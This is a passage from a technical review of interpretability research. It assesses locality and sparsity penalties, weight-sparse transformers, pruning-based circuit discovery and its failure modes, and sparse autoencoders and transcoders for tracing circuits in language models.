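Most of BIMT's improvement over ordinary training comes from L1, so the table supports a weaker claim than Nainani's conclusion that BIMT significantly improves circuit discovery. The plain L1 penalty doesn't depend on where neurons are placed, so swapping them should change only how the network is drawn. Yet L1's errors with and without swaps differ by 0.39 for loops and 0.31 for lines, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. BIMT beats L1 by 1.07 for loops, well above that variation, but by only 0.05 for lines.

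The study used one trained network per method and calculated error margins by resampling images, so they leave out variation between training runs. The gain in sparsity looks more reliable, since it appears in both tasks and swaps alone account for little of it. The practical benefits were small. Finding the loop circuit took 94 seconds with BIMT and 95 with the unpenalized network, and methods with swaps needed about 50% more memory during training.

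The best comparison with L1 comes from *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), which trained a recurrent network on 20 tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The network's 400 hidden neurons sat on a square grid, and about 100 of them mattered after training. The researchers grouped these neurons by the tasks they served, counted how many had no neighbor from their own group, and compared that count with the counts from 10,000 random shuffles of the neurons' positions. The BIMT network had far fewer isolated neurons than its shuffled versions, while networks trained with L1 or no penalty looked no different from theirs.

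That result is close to guaranteed, because without a length penalty, training doesn't favor placing similar neurons near each other. The more useful test compared trade-off curves between error and the number of active neurons, which doesn't depend on layout. BIMT had a better curve than L1 on the square grid, but the two curves were about the same when the neurons were on a line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks. A length penalty can therefore organize a network while making this trade-off little or no worse than with L1, but it doesn't reliably make the network sparser.

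Separate modules don't require a penalty based on distance, either. *Growing Brains* and its predecessor used one, but *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that modular connections emerged with a penalty motivated by noise in neurons, and didn't emerge without it. Such a penalty doesn't make modules easy to find, though, because the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task.

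### Language models laid out on a map

Researchers have begun to give the units of language models positions too, mostly to imitate the brain. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 small with 784 units per layer on a 28 × 28 grid. They put no cost on connections. Instead, they rewarded nearby units for having similar activations, which neuroscientists treat as a substitute for short wiring. If r lists the correlations between pairs of units and c lists how close the pairs are (one divided by the distance), the penalty for a layer is

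½ · (1 − correlation between r and c)

It is zero when similarity follows closeness perfectly.

The model developed clusters of units that respond more to nouns or to verbs. On Moran's I, a measure of how much neighbors resemble each other, it scored 0.48, against 0.11 for an ordinary model. Its prediction loss was 3.075, against the ordinary model's 2.966, so its perplexity was about 12% higher. It did worse on a grammar test (0.71 against 0.76) but slightly better on a set of other language tasks after further training (0.68 against 0.65).

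The reordering argument applies here too, because the ordinary model's units had no meaningful positions and a low score was to be expected. A stricter control would rearrange its units to put similar ones together before scoring it. The higher loss shows that the penalty changed the weights, but making neighbors alike is a strange way to look for sparse circuits, since it encourages many units to do nearly the same thing. Rathi and colleagues kept all the connections between layers and judged the model mainly by its resemblance to the brain.

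*Topoformer* (2025) is closer to BIMT because it restricts some of the connections inside attention to nearby units. It scales this up to a BERT model, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words, and presents spatial organization as a way to make models easier to interpret. When Rathi and colleagues examined that model, they found that its neighboring units were even more alike than TopoLM's, with a score of 0.66. Yet only about 11% of its units reliably distinguished nouns from verbs, so similarity between neighboring units doesn't guarantee that the map is meaningful.

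*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) applied a similar loss to GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT and reported no significant drop in performance. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) places vision, audio and language units on one shared sheet. A trained map projects each layer's activations onto the sheet, so the map may create some of the order found there.

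### Local connections without a length penalty

In a convolutional network, each neuron reads a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch. Li and colleagues proved that this design can require far fewer training examples than a fully connected network. In their task, each input is a list of d random numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the numbers in the first half add up to more than those in the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a fixed number of examples, however large d is, while a fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples if its training is rotation-invariant.

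Roughly, the d² arises because a rotation-invariant learner has to treat the split into two halves like any other split along rotated axes, and specifying one of those splits takes d²/4 numbers. For a 32 × 32 color picture, which has 3,072 inputs, that is about 2.4 million numbers. This proof doesn't cover Adam. For Adam, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap on a task resembling texture classification, with a number of examples that grows in proportion to d.

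However, the proof doesn't isolate the effect of short connections, because the label depends on inputs from the whole picture and the proof relies heavily on sharing weights across positions. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) separated short connections from weight sharing by training networks that kept the small patches but gave each patch its own weights. The numbers below are accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

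| Network | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Local and shared weights | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Local weights only | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% | 63.6% |

Locality accounts for most of the gap in both columns. Fully connected networks can represent everything the local ones can, so the difference comes from the solutions training produces.

Neyshabur then asked whether a fully connected network could learn locality by itself. The method, β-LASSO, is L1 with a harsher cutoff that sets every weight smaller than a threshold to zero after each step. It raised the shallow network's accuracy from 78.6% to 85.2%, almost as high as with built-in local connections. Plain L1 reached 82.5%. Each first-layer neuron ended up connected to a few scattered pixels within one small neighborhood, and the layer had fewer nonzero weights than the network with built-in local connections.

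β-LASSO contains no distances. It gives the same accuracy if we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, although the connections would then look scattered. The locality comes from the images, in which nearby pixels carry related information, and a preference for few connections was enough to bring it out.

Neurons can learn to respond to small regions of an image even without a preference for short connections. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons and no sparsity penalty to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one varying more rapidly across the picture than the other. After training, about half of the neurons each responded to one small region, and the other half had learned wave patterns. In larger networks, the small regions together covered the whole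 picture.

To measure how concentrated a neuron's weights are, they used

(sum of w⁴) / (sum of w²)²

This measure is 1 if a neuron has a single nonzero weight, and 1/784 if its 784 weights, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, are equally large. It rose during training for the local neurons and stayed low for the others.

They then repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The network solved this task almost as well, but every neuron learned waves and none became local. As with the square and the diamond, correlations between pairs weren't enough to reveal the axes. Gradient descent didn't favor individual pixels here, so the sharp edges must have made neurons local in the original experiment. Training also took a lot of data. Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 images per pixel in one experiment with a fixed training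 set.

Unlike pixels, the units in the middle of a language model have no positions before training starts, so whether their connections are short depends on where we place them. We can still ask whether a skill uses a small number of units, regardless of their positions.

### Does a skill have its own neurons?

Reordering can't create this functional locality, because it doesn't change how many neurons a skill uses. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested for it by removing neurons. If each skill had its own neurons, we could make a specialized model by deleting the rest.

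They began with a version of sparse parity in which several skills share a network. Each input has six switches and 18 data bits. Each switch selects three data bits, and the label is the parity of all selected bits. The network learned the parity for each switch alone, for the first three switches together, and for the last three together. The researchers then removed the neurons that mattered least for computing the parity of the first three switches together and briefly retrained the network on that skill.

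The pruned network could often still recover some of its performance on the last three switches, so the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the skills could be cleanly separated.

The researchers then trained the original network further on the first skill, adding a penalty called group lasso:

sum over neurons of √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

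This is an L1 penalty on whole neurons, so it favors a skill that needs few of them. Afterwards, many more neurons could be removed without losing the first skill, but the second couldn't be recovered at any level of pruning. The penalty concentrated the first skill in fewer neurons but erased the second instead of moving it to others. A method for sorting all of a model's skills into separate parts would also have to preserve the second skill.

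They found no clear boundary in a real language model either. In Llama-3.2-1B, they looked for MLP neurons that matter little for predicting Python code. Removing even a modest share of these neurons raised the loss quickly. Group lasso made the model easier to prune, but simply pruning the model and then retraining it on Python was more efficient. After moderate retraining, it made no difference whether they had removed the neurons that seemed least important or random ones.

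This is good evidence that neurons don't divide neatly into Python neurons and others, but it doesn't rule out more limited specialization. Python files also contain English comments and names, so predicting their text uses much of what the model has learned. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance from gradients, and these estimates agreed only moderately with the effect of removing the neuron. Retraining may also have repaired any damage from the random choice.

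A skill that uses many neurons can still be simple, as the scrambled wiring showed. Michaud and colleagues themselves start from the view that networks compute sparse features, each spread over many neurons.

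## What does training with few nonzero weights achieve?

Most of the benefit that researchers credited to short connections came from the L1 penalty, which reduces the number of connections regardless of their length. A more direct approach is to limit the number of nonzero weights and ignore distance.

Two earlier methods came close to training with few nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes one from 2022, softmax linear units, which changed the nonlinearity in MLP layers. It raised the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text, but it left the weights dense. The other method, pruning, deletes weights from a trained network. According to *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), earlier studies of pruned image classifiers found their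 individual units no easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of nonzero weights during training.

### Training a model that is mostly zeros

Gao and colleagues train models that resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels (coordinates). The training data is Python code written by other language models, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They do the same for the embeddings and biases.

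Training starts with a dense model, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The optimizer still computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a deleted connection can return if its update is large enough. Training also keeps at least four connections per neuron, because neurons otherwise tend to die.

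The models also have mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, all but the largest quarter of the activations are set to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the circuits, but too much made the models worse. One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores each possible next token based only on the current token. Without it, the few available weights would have to store which tokens often follow which.

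Limiting the number of nonzero weights should make the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels, because a neuron with a few dozen connections can't read a concept from a thousand channels. In the tiny network from the first section, a limit of six nonzero weights would rule out the scrambled wiring.

### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and in another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it.

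Each part, or node, is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single residual channel at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node gets an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node is kept. Otherwise, its activation is frozen at its average over the training text.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch directly, because a small change in the number usually changes nothing. The researchers therefore keep the hard switch when running the model but pretend it is a smooth S-shaped curve when computing gradients. They train the switches to minimize

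task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly the search prefers small circuits. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 = 0.86). The best settings differ between models and tasks, so each combination gets 256 pruning runs in search of good ones.

When the sparse and dense models had equal loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, at every target loss tested. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

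### What it costs

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model has more possible positions for its nonzero weights, and that the choice of positions itself carries information. Describing where a million nonzero weights are takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion.

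More training data doesn't help in the same way. It improves predictions, but the circuits generally get bigger.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose cores, which suit scattered weights better. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues don't expect the gap to close. They have given up on training the most capable models this way and aim instead for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3.

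That is far off. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed this problem and the cost of training as unsolved.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

The best example of a readable circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its task is to close a Python string with a double quote if it opened with one, and otherwise with a single quote. It works as follows:

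1. The embedding writes the opening quote into the residual stream, using different channels for the two kinds.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it classifies them.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The final token therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
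4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

To see how the third step works, suppose there are ten tokens, and the match between query and key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The head then gives the quote a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. (These numbers are made up, but the mechanism is the one in the circuit.)

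The researchers checked parts of this account on ordinary code as well as on the task. For instance, the query seems to be constant. Fixing it at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so treating it as constant is a good but imperfect approximation. In all kinds of code, another node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though not every node had such a clear pattern.

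Even this circuit isn't a separate module, since the two neurons and two attention channels at its center have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which it uses 9. The other circuits are messier. The part that tracks a variable's type has 7 attention channels with 100 connections, and Gao and colleagues explain it only partially. They chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each, so these circuits are probably among the easiest to understand.

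### Less sparse, or sparse in another basis?

Gao and colleagues pruned the dense model in the coordinates it came with, so the 16-fold difference does not by itself show that dense models compute in a more tangled way. Of their four kinds of nodes, only the neurons have coordinates fixed by the architecture of an ordinary transformer. The residual stream and the values inside the attention heads can be rotated without changing what the model computes.

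Suppose we take a sparse model, leave out the step that keeps only a quarter of the activations, and rotate its residual stream at random. The output stays the same, but a neuron that read two channels now reads all 2,048. If we pruned the model in these coordinates, its circuits would appear very large, although its computation is as simple as before.

An ordinary dense model may be in a similar position, because nothing in its training except the influence of Adam strongly encourages features to line up with residual channels. Sparse training encourages this because a rotated version of the same computation would need far more nonzero weights. The 16-fold difference may therefore come partly from a simpler computation and partly from better alignment. The effect of alignment could be large, as it was when Arora and colleagues compared neuron activations with MLP outputs.

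A good control would prune the dense model again after a change of basis, for example to its principal components or to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Gao and colleagues test many other choices in their appendices, including the learning rate and the pruning method, but not this one. Their result shows that sparse training produces circuits that are visible in the model's own coordinates, but it remains open whether the dense model computes less sparsely than the sparse one.

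The measure also counts edges, and a sparse model has few edges everywhere. For that reason alone, its circuit could have far fewer edges than a dense model's circuit with the same number of nodes. Fewer edges still make a circuit easier to follow, but they don't show that it involves fewer concepts.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, come closest to running the missing control. They start with a dense model and approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. This adds a new set of units between A and B, and each unit reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values to recover some of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch.

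| | Trained sparse | Dense model, factored afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
| Tokens used | 2.884 billion | 20.6 million |
| Loss on new text | 3.45 | 3.44 |

The token counts in the last column exclude GPT-2's original training. On two of the four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit did little harm or even helped, while the factored model's circuits passed the test. So a dense model can yield circuits about as compact as a sparse-trained model's.

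Factoring alone doesn't explain this result. When Yan and colleagues split one matrix using its singular value decomposition or a random rotation, the circuits needed more edges. They also couldn't make the factors arbitrarily sparse without changing their product. With 75% fewer nonzero weights in one matrix, the product differed from the original by about 40% of its size, although they had chosen the factors to preserve the model's behavior.

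The comparison is inconclusive because the sparsity was too mild. Both models had about 68% of their weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the sparse-trained model had no activation sparsity. Different settings or starting points can also produce different factors, so a compact circuit made of them isn't necessarily the one the dense model uses.

### Is it enough to remove weights afterwards?

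If sparse weights were enough to make computation simple, we could avoid sparse training by pruning an ordinary model. Zhang tested this on image transformers, removing 70% or 90% of their weights and retraining the models to recover accuracy. Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator".

The circuits of the pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the dense model, but slightly more nodes. The average circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. The pruned models' circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

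Zhang suggests that sparse training can organize a computation around the limit on nonzero weights, while pruning deletes connections from a computation that has already formed. This is plausible, but testing it would require training the same image model with sparse weights from the start, which the study didn't do.

Retraining has worked better when it limits attention between tokens instead of the number of nonzero weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) left the weights dense and added a gate to every pair of tokens in every head to control whether one could attend to the other. They then trained the model to close as many gates as possible without letting its loss rise above a set target. The pressure to close gates grows automatically when the loss is below the target.

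After retraining for sparse attention, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between parts of the model. OLMo-7B is much larger than any model trained with extremely sparse weights, but this method simplifies the movement of information between tokens and leaves each MLP layer as dense as before. The smaller circuits also belong to the retrained model, which may have replaced some of the original's mechanisms with simpler ones.

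### Do dense models use the same mechanisms?

Sparse models would be more useful if their circuits also explained dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they do: a mistake that sparse and dense models share, and a way to connect the two kinds of model.

The mistake comes from a circuit that determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

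An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so both are on the correct side of the threshold. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

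The unpruned sparse model failed on long nested lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before it contained an extra opening bracket. The researchers had predicted these errors from the circuit before seeing them, which is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, even though their simplified diagram leaves out 59 smaller parts.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, but long lists could cause failures for other reasons. For example, attention has to pick out the relevant brackets from more tokens, whether or not the model then averages them. A better test would be to look for the average inside the dense model and change it.

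Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens. The overlap is about as large as that between two dense models with different starting weights. This is weaker evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

The second approach trains a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connects the two through "bridges". Before every attention and MLP layer, one linear map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a further step keeps only the largest values. Another linear map translates back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid runs, in which one model computes the first few layers and the other computes the rest, for matching the dense model's predictions. With eight such layers, there are 256 ways to mix the two models, so training uses only those that switch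 once.

They then used a bridge to translate two changes from the sparse model to the dense model. The first change was to a channel of the sparse model that indicates the type of quote. They gave the dense model a string with a double quote, worked out how the channel would change for a single quote, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The probability of a single quote rose steeply. The second change was to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon. It made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", though the effect was smaller.

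These experiments show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's behavior, but not that the dense model computes those directions by the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers explicitly trained the bridges to produce translations that work, and they picked both channels by hand. One could also find a direction for quote type without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one kind of string from those on the other. It would be more convincing to translate a whole circuit into the dense model and show that removing it there makes the model fail at the circuit's task and no other.

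Gao and colleagues note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's residual stream. A bridged circuit is therefore another description in a learned basis and needs the same checks as any other such description.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Even in the sparse model, a small circuit that solves the task may not be the one the model uses. An independent replication in 2026 studied this in models trained on simple English stories, using three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

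The replication mostly confirmed the main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse training isn't just a result of sparse models having fewer edges to count.

The circuits were less reassuring, because pruning also found one for a nonsense task made up for the replication. In this task, the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which nothing in the training text would teach. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this, typically with more than 95% probability on the required word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the real skill and the invented one did differ somewhat. But a model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30, and a good search may find one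 that does almost any simple task.

Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. In one circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names after pruning. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In a third case, the full model used an attention head to attend to the name. The pruned model spread its attention evenly instead, but still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

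The clearest failure came from the task with two names, as in "when Leo got lost, Mia helped him", where the pronoun should match the first name. The replication pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so the pronoun could be predicted either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model got 89% of these sentences right. It also got 81% right when both names had the same gender, where the second rule always fails, so it could not have relied on that rule.

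The replication ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits solved the task with a rule the model didn't use, and they were wrong on nearly every sentence with two names of the same gender.

Normalization is one reason a pruned circuit can be misleadingly small. Suppose that in the full model, many nodes together contribute 1 to the right answer, in a residual stream of size 10. After normalization, the contribution is 0.1. A pruned circuit may keep only a tenth of the original contribution, but if it also shrinks the stream to size 1, the normalized contribution is still 0.1. A few nodes can therefore have the same effect as many. When the replication held the normalization at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. This change made them generalize better in a larger model but worse in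 a smaller one, so it only partly solves the problem.

The replication's author concluded that these results show a problem with the pruning method and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, but sparse training's main result also relies on pruning, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with a better method. The findings also don't fully apply to the original circuits. The replication replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used average activations. Gao and colleagues also studied a few circuits by hand and, for the bracket task, tested their explanation on the full model.

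Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values the node takes on other text, and a circuit passes if the model still performs the task. They found it much harder to pass than a test that freezes those activations at their average.

In response to the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing weights proposed another remedy, which is to remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit or have an adversary pick the most damaging subset. If pruning can choose exactly which nodes to remove, it can remove nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit add 3 and −3 to the score of the right answer. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit looks complete, but removing only one changes the score by 3. A faithful circuit should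 still work under either test. The adversary needs limits, such as having to make one choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Some methods for splitting weights into parts already train against ablations of this kind.

Careful pruning can find nodes that matter. Zhang trained the switches to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and stopped normalization from amplifying what was left. Zhang then pruned weights from the dense image model without retraining and restored only the weights in one class's circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' scores, while restoring the same number of weights in random nodes or in other classes' circuits undid at most 42%. Accuracy on the American alligator class fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after its circuit was restored.

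*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) also reports very similar circuits from five random starts on a two-name task in Llama-3.2-1B. These results are more stable than the replication's, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful, since every run could find the same shortcut.

### Can we describe a single weight?

One way to avoid pruning is to study what each weight does across all text instead of on a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this on Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, the replication's sparse model and its dense counterpart, and the dense model Pythia-70m.

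For each weight in their sample, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions as guesses about when the weight matters. For example, one function might return true only for the words "import" and "from".

They tested each function by restoring the weight only where the function is true, then only where it is false. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0000 and rises to 2.0010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, which undoes 90% of the increase. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the loss to 2.0008, which undoes 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of all tokens. A function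 that is true at random can't score much above 0.5.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
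| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models grows as the test gets stricter. In the sparse models, real differences between weights accounted for about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores. In Pythia-70m, they accounted for less than half, and the rest depended on which text the researchers used.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation, but they are counting the zeros, which make up about 98 or 99% of the weights and do nothing.

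Individual weights also have larger effects in sparse models, which makes them easier to describe. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably, while the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. Larger effects don't explain the whole gap, because the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

The scores also depend on the choice of basis. The weights in this study connect neurons to residual channels, so in a dense model they depend on how the residual stream happens to be rotated. The low scores show that a dense model's weights are hard to describe in its given coordinates, but a better basis might give higher scores.

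Examining weights can reveal details that activations don't show. In the code model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In the replication's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has some weights that activate it for "said" or "whispered" and others that suppress it for "thought" or "believed".

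The pass rates also depend on what the descriptions can express. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions take only a few nearby tokens as input, so they can't describe a weight that depends on the meaning of a passage. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the input was only the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Adding the eight preceding tokens raised the score to 0.83.

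## In which basis do ordinary language models look sparse?

Many of a dense model's weights may be hard to describe only because people have looked at them in an unhelpful basis. Researchers have tried learned dictionaries, the models' own neurons, and bases chosen to keep interactions between layers few, all on language models trained without a sparsity constraint. How sparse a model looks depends on the choice of basis and on how researchers decide which units matter.

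### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can encode the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors the encoding with a single active feature.

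The penalty also shrinks the activation. If the diagonal feature has activation a, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 4.8 instead of 5, so the reconstructed vector is too short. Farnik and colleagues avoid this by using an SAE variant that has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error as a separate term, so the features and the error sum exactly to the original activation. Both can serve as nodes in a circuit.

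To find the nodes that matter, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A node's effect is the change in the model's preference between "is" and "are" when the node takes the value it has in the other input. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each node, so they estimated it by multiplying the change in the node's activation by the slope of the preference with respect to that activation. Because the slope may vary between the node's two values, they averaged it over ten points in that range, a method called integrated gradients.

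On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of the model's behavior. With neurons as nodes, about 1,500 were needed to account for half. Two details of how the nodes were counted favor the features, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that learned features are the better basis.

One problem is that an error node represents a whole leftover vector but counts as a single node. Marks and colleagues note that this makes the comparison unfair, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The other problem is that their "neurons" were coordinates of the same outputs and of the residual stream, where the basis isn't privileged.

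A circuit small enough to read also explains less of the model's behavior. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers annotated a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuit has two pathways. In one, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry the subject's number past it.

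The features do have predictable effects, though. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. After the researchers removed the features that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, accuracy rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%.

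### Following features from layer to layer

SAEs on an MLP layer's input and output show which features go in and which come out, but not how the layer computes one from the other. A transcoder replaces the layer with a much wider MLP layer in which few hidden units are active at once. Each hidden unit writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction, and a unit in a later layer reads from the stream along another. The first unit's direct effect on the later one is therefore its activation times the dot product of the two directions.

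Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to cross-layer transcoders. A feature in such a transcoder reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a(j) lists the activations of the features that read at layer j, the predicted MLP output at layer i is

ŷ(i) = W(1→i) · a(1) + W(2→i) · a(2) + … + W(i→i) · a(i)

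Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the chains of features a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter path misdescribes the original model if that model really builds up "Copenhagen" step by step.

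They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge's strength is the source node's activation times the weight between the two nodes, summed over all direct paths. These effects are linear only because the method freezes the attention weights and the normalization at the values they had on that prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph must be pruned, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behavior.

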